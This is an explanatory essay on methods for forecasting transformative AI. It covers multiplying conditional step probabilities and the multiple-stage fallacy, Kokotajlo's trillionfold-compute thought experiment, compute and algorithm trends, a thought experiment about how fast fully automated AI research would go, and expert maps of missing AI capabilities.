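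Paul thought the brain estimate was far too high. He argued that, if it were right, reproducing the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Sanders replied that the authors didn't believe AI would have to simulate neurons precisely. Paul still couldn't see where their central estimate came from. Lowering that estimate by even two orders of magnitude would substantially raise the step's probability, and therefore the overall forecast.

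### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of the design often cite the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term used by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 article on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

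*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post that defends the method, quotes Yudkowsky's objection in full. He identifies three mistakes:

- **Using unconditional probabilities.** The forecaster estimates each stage as things look today, instead of imagining a world where all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know the rule tend not to adjust far enough, because an imagined surprise is less persuasive than a real one.
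- **Leaving out alternative routes.** If the outcome can happen without one of the stages, that stage isn't necessary.
- **Avoiding extreme numbers.** People like to give probabilities near the middle, so a long enough list makes almost anything look impossible. Sceptics also have a reason to make the list longer.

The third mistake can be large even when each number looks reasonable. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a ten-step chain more than an 11% chance, whatever the steps are. At 95% a step, the same chain has a 60% chance, yet choosing 80% over 95% may look like ordinary caution.

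The first mistake is harder to see, so here is an invented example. Suppose a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the fast world, AI research is easy and each of ten necessary steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the slow world, research is hard and each step has a 30% chance. Within each world, the steps are independent.

Each step, considered alone, has a 60% chance, halfway between 90% and 30%. Multiplying ten of these gives:

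0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

But the forecaster is in one world or the other for all ten steps. The correct calculation is:

½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 ≈ 17%

The naive answer is too low by a factor of nearly thirty, even though every individual estimate was correct, because it ignores the evidence each success gives about which world we are in. The first step is three times as likely to succeed in the fast world, so its success raises the chance that we are in the fast world from 50% to 75%. The second step then has a 75% chance of succeeding, not 60%. After two successes, the chance that we are in the fast world is 90%, and the third step has an 84% chance of succeeding. By the fifth step, the chance of success is 89%. Multiplying all ten updated probabilities gives the same 17%.

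A partial correction doesn't help much. If the forecaster moves each later estimate only half as far from 60% as the evidence warrants, the product is still below 4%. This is Yudkowsky's point about imagined surprises, and it is the hardest part of the objection to answer because nobody can easily tell from the finished numbers whether a forecaster has adjusted enough.

### Whether the authors made these mistakes

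Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, and they explicitly estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Sanders said that this made their forecasts much more optimistic, because they expected early forms of AGI to speed up both progress and investment.

They may still have adjusted too little. The hidden question here is how much AI will speed up its own development, just as the hidden question in the two-worlds example was whether research is easy. If AI systems can do most AI research, then better algorithms, lower running costs and better robots could all follow quickly, and success at one step should greatly raise the odds of the others. Sanders and Paul both thought this was probably their biggest disagreement. Sanders doubted that even human-level AI researchers would produce transformative AGI overnight, since they would still need time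 and computing power to run experiments.

Chips and power also raise a timing problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* includes a reply arguing that if an early AGI takes 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations to train, it cannot help build the chip factories its own training requires. A forecaster can assume help only from its predecessors, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that is expensive to run. This restriction is sound because, when the steps share a deadline, success at one helps another only if it comes early enough.

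The criticism that the argument leaves out alternative routes is partly right. Paul called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" and compared it to asking whether the sum of five independent, normally distributed numbers will be above its average. The chance is one half. Requiring all five numbers to be above their own averages would give (½)^5, or about 3%, because that calculation ignores cases where a very high number makes up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots.

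Sanders answered that the authors had used conditional probabilities. As Paul pointed out, this doesn't meet the objection. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all five numbers are above average, but the question was about the sum. The full calculation is:

P(target) = P(target with all ten steps) + P(target without at least one step)

A product of ten probabilities can cover only the first term. The second term is zero only if every step is truly necessary.

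The steps differ in how well they pass this test. The robot step passes fairly well, because the target is nearly all valuable work and much of that is physical. Sanders doubted that existing robot bodies could do most human jobs, even if a human-level mind controlled them. He noted that people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them. If the target were something an AI scientist could achieve from inside a data centre, robots wouldn't be a necessary step.

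The algorithm step is less clear, because a method that fails with a small amount of computing may work with a large amount. Another participant in the discussion thought that the methods of 2023 would probably be enough if a developer had 10^50 FLOP, a physically unattainable amount. Sanders put the chance that such a system would work on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Both views could be reasonable, because "we have the algorithms" means little without a stated amount of computing. Sanders said the step means algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. This definition makes the 60% easier to interpret, but it also makes the step overlap with the one on running cost.

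Paul acknowledged that his early criticism of the running-cost step went too far. The paper had considered the possibility that AI could be much more efficient than the brain, and by his account it gave a 20% chance to a thousandfold improvement. So the 16% already included some of the trade-off between hardware and software.

### In defence of the chain

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is not a fallacy in itself. If the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right, however small. A critic who finds 0.4% absurd still has to identify which step is unnecessary or which probability is too low.

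The authors challenged critics to do this, and argued that getting above 10% would require probabilities that seem unreasonably high. With ten equally likely steps, each would need a 79% chance to give 10% overall, and a 93% chance to give 50%. Sanders also denied that a very low forecast must come from overconfidence. His individual estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and he said their product was small because he was uncertain about each one. He thought Paul's position was more confident, since Paul considered it very likely both that the algorithms would be found and that AI would improve itself rapidly.

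That argument works only if the uncertainties are about different things. In the two-worlds example, the forecaster is very uncertain about all ten steps, but the correct answer is still 17% because the uncertainty about each step has the same source.

The authors' forecast of a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100 is better evidence that their method isn't a trick. Ten steps can produce 41% only if they average about 91% each, so the authors were evidently willing to give high probabilities when there was enough time. Sanders later guessed, without much thought, that the chance by 2053 might be 3%. Ten more years would allow developers to build factories, gather slow feedback from the real world and recover from setbacks. If all this is right, the 0.4% forecast is mainly a claim about how little can be done in twenty years.

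*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* also defends its author's use of a chain of steps to estimate whether cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky had called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. The author replied that he had used conditional probabilities, saw no serious alternative route, and had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted one mistake in an earlier version, which had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine earlier steps succeeding and fully adjust the probabilities of later steps, so forecasts of this kind deserve less weight.

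His positive example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. Analysts estimate the share who continue at each stage and multiply the shares. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can measure its conditional probabilities directly, for example by counting how many of the people who put something in a basket go on to pay. AI forecasters have no comparable data on how often cheap robots follow the invention of AGI.

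Silver's forecast isn't strong evidence against the method either, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The later gap between 25% and 75% is more informative, because it suggests that Silver's figures for the final stages didn't reflect that a candidate who reached them would have to be stronger than he had seemed.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who thinks transformative AI could arrive by many routes may add up their probabilities. Suppose there are five routes with a 20% chance each. The sum is 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

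1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If all five depend on the same undiscovered algorithm, the answer could be close to 20%. Avoiding extreme numbers makes this error worse too, but here it makes the total too high. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of ten routes that should get 1% adds them up to 50%, when the true chance is at most 10%. This mistake is harder to catch than the opposite one, because people who say there are many ways something could happen rarely write down the numbers.

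### The running-cost and algorithm steps since 2023

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that 16% is too low for running costs, but doesn't settle the question. To improve by five orders of magnitude in twenty years, costs must fall by a factor of about 1.8 each year. If computing per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the rate in *Slowdown After 2028*, better chips would cut costs by a factor of about 840 over that time, or nearly three of the five orders of magnitude. In the rough reconstruction above, that alone would raise the step's probability to about 26%.

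Software has been improving faster, at least twofold a year even on the Safety Report's lowest estimate. If running costs fell at that rate, on top of the gains from cheaper chips, the whole gap would close in about eleven years. (The authors' range for the computing AI needs already allows for some software progress, so a forecaster shouldn't add this trend to the 26%.)

The software estimate covers training, not running a finished model, and it doesn't measure the cost of an hour of human-level work across nearly all jobs. Developers have also been using some of their savings to run models for longer on each question, which raises the cost of each answer. A fall in the price of a fixed ability therefore doesn't guarantee that the hardest human jobs will become cheap to automate.

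Progress in algorithms is also encouraging. For example, reinforcement learning produced a jump in test scores. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes computers that can converse and think about hard problems. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the test results support this description.

However, most of this progress has come where Sanders would expect it to be easiest. As in a game of Go, a computer can easily check a mathematical proof or a piece of software, and the model can try again at once. The 60% was for learning nearly any human task, including those where feedback is slow and mistakes are expensive. Recent results are good evidence that the methods work when feedback is easy to get, but much weaker evidence that they work for the jobs Sanders thought would be bottlenecks.

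The simplest way to update the 2043 forecast is to change the two probabilities and multiply again. Raising the probability of the running-cost step to 50% and the algorithms step to 90% brings the total from 0.4% to about 1.9%. Even if both steps were certain, the total would be only 4.2%, because the other eight steps would keep their original probabilities.

But changing only those two numbers repeats the mistake in the two-worlds example. If algorithms and running costs are improving faster than the authors expected, that is some evidence that AI progress is generally easier, so the learning and robot steps should become more likely too. The total could then rise well above 4%. How far it rises depends on how much these steps have in common, and three years of better software are little evidence about the price of a robot hand.

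The same news should sometimes raise the probability of one step and lower that of another. OpenAI also observed that daily life changed little after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. If the authors are right that pressure for regulation will grow as AI approaches human ability, a forecaster who raises the probability of the robot step after good news about software should also lower the 70% for the regulation step.

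## Imagining that one constraint is gone

Setting one step of a chain to 100% shows how much that step was lowering the forecast. A forecaster can do something similar without a chain by imagining that one constraint is gone and estimating how likely transformative AI would then be. The constraint is a serious bottleneck if transformative AI would probably arrive soon without it. Otherwise, something else is in the way.

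The main example is *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), a forum post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo thought that many arguments about when transformative AI will arrive came down to whether developers could build it just by using more computing power. With unlimited computing power they obviously could, because they could search through possible designs until one worked. The useful question is whether a large but limited amount would be enough, and he set the limit at 10^35 FLOP.

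### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo imagines a "Compute Fairy" that makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and network speeds to match. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In the hypothetical, their developers would use 10^35 FLOP. Students' laptops would also be a trillion times faster, but researchers would still have only the ideas of 2020.

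Kokotajlo asked what AI projects could build in this world, and how likely transformative AI would be by the end of 2020. He answered the first question with five imaginary projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to about the size of a human brain. It practises all 30,000 games in the Steam online store for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft. That takes only a tenth of the budget, so it also learns to predict missing words, pictures and video, and chats with billions of people.
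- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3 had. Users build a library of small tasks for it, such as checking a fact or splitting a plan into parts, and the model learns to combine them. Developers then run 50,000 of these combinations for about three simulated years each, copy the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights is a simulation of evolution, in case intelligence has an ingredient that nobody has found. By an estimate that Kokotajlo cites, repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient. Its designers could start with large-brained animals, make big brains cheap to feed, and give food to creatures that solve puzzles.
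- Skunkworks designs machines such as rocket engines. It tests them in simulations with a million times more computing than engineers used in 2021, and tries 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.
- Neuromorph is a rough copy of a brain. Developers scan a brain, fill in the missing details at random, and run the result for a simulated year, which takes about 10^25 FLOP. They can afford to do this 10 billion times, adjusting the details as they go.

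Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this world at 90%. His own reasoning suggested 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and for the judgment of people who disagreed.

### From a probability to a date

The figure of 10^35 comes from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her model starts with a probability distribution for how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with present knowledge, and 10^35 is roughly the median. She then projects how quickly developers will get there. By Kokotajlo's account, she expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, better algorithms to have a similar effect, and higher spending to add up to five orders of magnitude once. Thirty years allow twelve halvings, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, so by 2050:

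3.6 (cheaper computing) + 3.6 (better algorithms) + 5 (more spending) ≈ 12

Someone who gives the hypothetical an 80% chance instead of 50% has to move 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 to below it. Kokotajlo spread them in proportion to the probability already there, which multiplies each cumulative probability below 10^35 by 1.6. Cotra's model reaches 30% shortly after 2040. The multiplier raises that to 48%, so the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2040.

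A high answer to the hypothetical means that existing ideas would be good enough if computers were faster, so computing power is the bottleneck. Even then, buying chips may not be the quickest route, since a better algorithm might reach the same point with far fewer. A low answer means that even a trillionfold increase in computing power wouldn't make up for something else that is missing, such as an idea or the right training data, but it doesn't identify what that is.

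The size of the increase matters too, because a hypothetical only helps find disagreements if people answer it differently. Kokotajlo suggested trying 10^29 if everyone finds 10^35 plainly sufficient, and 10^41, enough to repeat evolution without shortcuts, if everyone finds 10^35 insufficient.

### Inputs without outcomes

One published review praised the question but found the five projects unconvincing, because Kokotajlo described their inputs but not their outputs. The reviewer pointed out that a small version of Amp, with about 1,600 generations of 1,600 programs, could run on GPT-3's budget. Nobody could tell whether 1,600 generations would be too few or 50,000 would be enough, because no known rule connects the number of generations to the resulting abilities.

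Adam, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret made a related complaint in *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*. They found the projects worrying, but they wanted a reason to expect GPT-7 to do well at the tasks Amp needs, particularly any at which GPT-3 had shown no big improvement.

Kokotajlo accepted that he had explained only how developers would train the systems. He had wanted to keep the post short and was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. He said he could have argued from scaling laws, but his main aim was to isolate the most important disagreement. That is a good defence of the question, but the 90% still rests mostly on his intuition.

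Neuromorph is the easiest project to check, because a small version is already affordable. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, applied its method to a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which he priced at about $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a simulation as capable as the worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to copy per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. For years, researchers have had the computing power this task should need, so the obstacle must be something else. Kokotajlo already considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, though he still gave it more than a 50% chance.

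Other readers found shortages that faster computers wouldn't fix. An aerospace engineer said many of his problems were limited by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity. Better simulations can't help much if nobody has measured what they should reproduce. Amp has a similar problem, because it needs 10^17 data points. If these are tokens, that is 200 times the text on the indexed web and five times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of all usable data in 2030.

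### What twelve orders of magnitude imply about six

Adam and his colleagues also objected that nobody would have a trillion times more computing any time soon. In the discussion of *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect it either. He used the extreme case to estimate the chance that six orders of magnitude would be enough. Six would bring training runs to 10^29 FLOP, about what Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030, so a short-range forecast depends mostly on this inference from the extreme case.

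One reviewer rejected the argument, asking why showing how to make a product for a trillion dollars should raise the chance of making it for a million. Kokotajlo answered with an example. Suppose you have no idea whether a local bridge will need a hundred tons of steel or a billion, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You would rule out the highest figures and raise the probability of all the others, including the lowest.

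Another participant showed when this reasoning fails. Imagine tossing two coins. You score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and spreading its 25% over the other scores in proportion gives 67% for a 1 and 33% for a 2. The right answer is 50% each, because the tosses are independent. Similarly, someone may think that transformative AI could need little computing only if researchers stumble on a powerful combination of methods. Evidence that plain scaling would eventually work shouldn't much change how likely they think it is that little computing will be enough.

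Kokotajlo's better argument was that a sharp peak is hard to justify. A forecaster who gives 80% to the first twelve orders of magnitude but only 20% to the first six must put 60% on the next six and just 20% on everything beyond. Kokotajlo saw no reason to be so much more confident in 11 orders of magnitude than in 13. The reviewer disagreed, arguing that if a trillionfold increase failed, the difficulty would have to be fundamental, and another factor of ten would hardly help. Forecasters with a less extreme starting point can avoid the dispute. Joe Carlsmith, for example, gave 65% to the first twelve and 25% to the first six, which needs no sharp peak.

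### How far the real increase has gone

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would be 3.6 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. If compute grew fivefold a year from that level, runs would reach 10^35 FLOP by about 2037. If growth instead slowed to 1.4-fold a year after a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, they would reach 10^35 around 2069.

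Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the mark. If computing needs halve every eight months, they halve nine times in six years, a reduction of 2.7 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the forum post's figure gives growth in effective compute of about 6.3 orders of magnitude since GPT-3, roughly half the distance on this scale.

AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, which is mild evidence against high answers. Kokotajlo thought the first six orders of magnitude deserved about as much probability as the next six, so his 90% splits into 45% and 45%. If the first six are used up without success, the chance that twelve are enough falls to 45/55, or 82%. Carlsmith's 65% splits into 25% and 40%, so it falls to 40/75, or 53%.

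Even that update is probably too large. Kokotajlo expected developers to have until 2030 to exploit the first six, adoption takes time, and algorithmic gains on tests may not carry over to most jobs. Most importantly, only the largest runs, in a few companies' enormous data centres, have grown this much, whereas in the hypothetical every student could train a model a trillion times larger and try thousands of odd ideas.

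The estimates are also uncertain. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that Epoch AI infers some language models' compute from their benchmark scores. An analyst can't use those figures to test whether compute produces good scores, because the figures already depend on those scores.

Developers don't always put extra computing into larger runs, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller run to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training, which gave better returns. Post-training is the later stage that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, an increase that the size of its largest run doesn't reflect.

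### Running the hypothetical backwards

People find it hard to imagine a trillion times more of anything. It may be easier to imagine having less, and then to reason by symmetry. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), used this approach to estimate how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. They compared three invented companies with the same total computing:

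| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a fast-growing AI company | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

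AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people do. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess was twenty times. Anyone who thinks computing alone limits research should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, but few people would expect that.

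AutomatedCorp also has very little computing for its staff, with one H100-year for each year of one person's work, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. The symmetry may fail because of this shortage. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this possibility to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times more water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, since computing has remained useful to it while growing by seven orders of magnitude since 2012.

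A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the bottleneck might be experiments near the size of the largest models, whose number hadn't grown. Developers could hardly have discovered how to train reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, because it was too weak to learn to reason. Greenblatt suggested that fast researchers could aim for smaller final models, of perhaps 10^25 FLOP, and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set them back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Another critic argued that SlowCorp would struggle partly because today's methods suit today's balance of people and chips. That part of SlowCorp's slowdown doesn't imply a matching speedup for AutomatedCorp, so the tenfold estimate is probably too high as a minimum.

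The effects of smaller changes in computing are easier to estimate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that once AI matches the best human researchers, a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. One standard deviation would move someone from the middle of a profession to about the 84th percentile. The estimate draws on exam results. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations higher, depending on the exam.

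This is the kind of rule that Kokotajlo's five projects lacked, though the post calls itself speculative and exams are a poor stand-in for jobs. The rule also becomes harder to interpret as the increase grows. Six orders of magnitude would add 7.2 standard deviations, and Redwood Research thinks human variation probably ends seven to nine standard deviations above the median. Twelve orders of magnitude would add more than 14, and no comparison between people can illustrate a difference that large.

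### Existence proofs

Sometimes a constraint is already absent in nature. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people learn from far less data than AI systems do and run on about 100 watts. At that rate, the 27 megawatts used to train Llama 3.1 405B could power 270,000 people. Human beings therefore show that intelligence doesn't inherently require a power station or the whole internet.

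The same argument applies to computing. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that a brain does 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP of computing in a lifetime, a range that includes the compute used to train GPT-3. If they are right, the hardware of 2020 was already enough for somebody who knew the right method.

But nobody did know it, and an existence proof doesn't show how long the search will take. People could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Evolution produced the brain's design, and Cotra estimates that this took 10^41 FLOP, at least 17 orders of magnitude more than one lifetime of learning.

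To get a date, a forecaster also needs a rate of improvement, and there is one for energy. By Greenblatt and Lifland's figures, an H100 does at least as much arithmetic per second as a brain. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, then in eight or nine years the same arithmetic will take 100 watts instead of 1,700. There is no such trend for data, because a method can save computing without needing fewer examples. *But won't we run out of data* argues that a shortage will last only until somebody invents a more efficient method, which could take two years or thirty.

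### Removing each constraint in turn

A forecaster can put the same kind of question about each physical or technical input, with a fixed target and deadline:

| Constraint removed | Question | A likely reason for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Data | With good examples of every kind of work, would today's methods and chips be enough? | Learning from so many examples takes more chips than developers have |
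| Algorithms | If developers knew the best possible learning method, would today's chips and data be enough? | Some jobs still require slow practice in the physical world |
| Hardware | With a million times more chips and power to run them, would today's methods and data be enough? | Models run out of useful data, or an idea is missing |
| Energy | With unlimited electricity at every site, would much larger training runs produce transformative AI? | Factories can't supply enough chips to use the electricity |

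Considering each constraint separately can hide a bottleneck. Suppose chips and power would each allow a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and data would allow 10^31. Removing only the chip limit or only the power limit would not allow a larger run, because the other limit would still apply. A forecaster who went down the table one constraint at a time would therefore rule out both, even though removing them together would allow a run 50 times larger.

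The opposite error can occur when one input can replace another. More examples might make up for a poor learning method, and a better method might need fewer examples. Both questions could then get high answers, even though solving either problem would be enough.

Kokotajlo avoided some of this by removing several constraints at once. He added memory and bandwidth after readers pointed out that faster processors would be useless without them, and Adam objected that bandwidth grows much more slowly than processing speed. He also removed the energy constraint, which got little notice. One reader calculated that even at the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and with a million erasures per operation, 10^35 FLOP would take nearly three times the electricity the world generated in 2022. A high answer to his question is therefore evidence about all of these constraints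 together, and a forecaster who wants to know which one matters has to put them back one at a time. With only four on the list, testing all six pairs is also practical.

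## Mapping missing capabilities and what depends on them

The fourth design is to identify what current AI systems can't do and which of those gaps prevent progress on others. This is more specific than listing "algorithms" as a bottleneck, and it addresses what would still be missing if more computing power weren't enough, which Kokotajlo's question leaves open.

In *Artificial Canaries* (2024), Cremer and Whittlestone set out a method, first published in 2021, for mapping missing capabilities and what depends on them. They wanted early warnings of transformative AI, which they define more loosely than Karnofsky, as advances that could affect society in significant ways that are hard to reverse. They call these warnings "canaries", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. In their view, surveys that ask experts for dates can't show why the experts disagree or what would change their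 minds.

### From limitations to a map

The method starts with interviews. The organisers ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about which human abilities machines still lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking the machine-learning researchers to name the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because this is outside their expertise. Instead, the organisers turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, the complaint that models stop learning once training ends becomes the milestone "continual learning". The organisers can then survey a larger group to check which milestones are widely accepted.

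Next, experts connect the milestones with arrows to make a dependency map. At minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can agree on a stricter meaning, in which B is impossible without A. The experts can draw maps separately and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree.

The last step is to look for milestones that matter more than the rest. Some have many outgoing arrows, so reaching them would unlock many others. Others are bottlenecks, because they are the only way to reach something important further on. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, described an earlier version of the method that counted only outgoing arrows. That rule would miss a milestone that has only one outgoing arrow but on which everything important depends.

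The target can be a particular use of AI. For example, researchers could ask people who run online political campaigns what would make elections easier to manipulate. If voters tend to stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language is the bottleneck, and a second group of experts can map the skills a convincing bot would need.

### What the 25 experts named

For a fuller trial, Cremer and Whittlestone chose high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is an easier target than transformative AI, because such a system could exist without anyone deploying it.

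They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest worked in fields such as philosophy, cognitive psychology, mathematics and animal cognition. The interviewer asked what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do, and which of its limits others had missed.

The answers produced 32 milestones of very different kinds. Grammar and mathematical reasoning are skills, while learning from small amounts of data is a way of acquiring skills. Interpretability is people's ability to understand what happens inside a network. The list also contains near-duplicates, because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms. For example, "continual learning" means learning as new data arrives, and "learning from dynamic data" means learning from a changing stream of data, so an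 arrow between them may only connect two names for one problem.

Three milestones on the finished map looked like good candidates for early warnings:

- **Variable binding** is the ability to form abstract, separate representations and attach symbols to them, much as *x* in an equation can stand for any number. Cremer and Whittlestone thought it would underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
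- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They expected it to unlock continual learning and the ability to revise old conclusions when new information arrives.
- **Positing unobservables** is the ability to use concepts for things that aren't visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions. They placed it between forming abstract concepts and reasoning about causes.

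The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew every arrow themselves, and they call the map "far from definitive". The three candidates are therefore two researchers' hypotheses, and the number of people interviewed does not make them more credible.

The results can also depend on how finely researchers divide the milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that a poorly understood milestone probably consists of several smaller ones. If flexible memory had three outgoing arrows and researchers split it into three milestones with one arrow each, it would no longer stand out, although nothing about AI would have changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect maps of narrow, near-term targets to be more reliable than maps of human-level AI. They would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one, but they recognise that a good map could speed up AI by showing researchers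 what to work on.

### How one arrow removes a bottleneck

A small invented map shows how much can depend on one arrow. It has six milestones, and the target is AI that can do most office work:

- abstract representations → flexible memory
- abstract representations → very long inputs
- flexible memory → continual learning
- continual learning → projects lasting months
- projects lasting months → most office work

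"Very long inputs" means the ability to take in a shelf of documents at once. We assume that developers can achieve a milestone as soon as they have achieved any one of the milestones that point to it.

AI can do office work only if it has flexible memory, continual learning and the ability to carry out long projects, so each of these is a bottleneck. Nothing else depends on the ability to handle very long inputs.

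Suppose developers discover that a system can get through a long project by writing notes and rereading all of them every morning. This adds one arrow, from very long inputs to projects lasting months. Flexible memory and continual learning stop being bottlenecks, although neither has become easier to achieve. Long projects remain a bottleneck because both routes pass through them. A forecaster who only counted outgoing arrows would miss the change, because flexible memory and continual learning have as many as before.

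The extra arrow can also change a forecast considerably. Suppose developers already have abstract representations and have a 50% chance of achieving flexible memory by the deadline. If they do, they have a 50% chance of achieving continual learning too. The chance that long projects come within reach is then 25%. If the route through very long inputs has an independent 40% chance, the total becomes:

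1 − (0.75 × 0.6) = 55%

But perhaps long projects need both continual learning and very long inputs. In that case the new arrow adds a requirement, and the chance falls:

0.25 × 0.4 = 10%

The two maps look identical, and Cremer and Whittlestone's minimum definition of an arrow fits both. A forecaster who wants probabilities from a map has to note beside each milestone whether it requires all the milestones with arrows leading to it or just one.

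Researchers disagree about whether this dependency exists. Developers already use long inputs to make up for missing memory, for example by giving a model an entire codebase to read. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They consider this one inefficient and expensive, and think it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

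### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues look for gaps by comparing AI with people instead of asking experts what is missing. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take the list of abilities to compare from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Most major intelligence tests now draw on this theory.

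The definition has ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts, culture and common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
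| Working memory | Keeping information in mind while using it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
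| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

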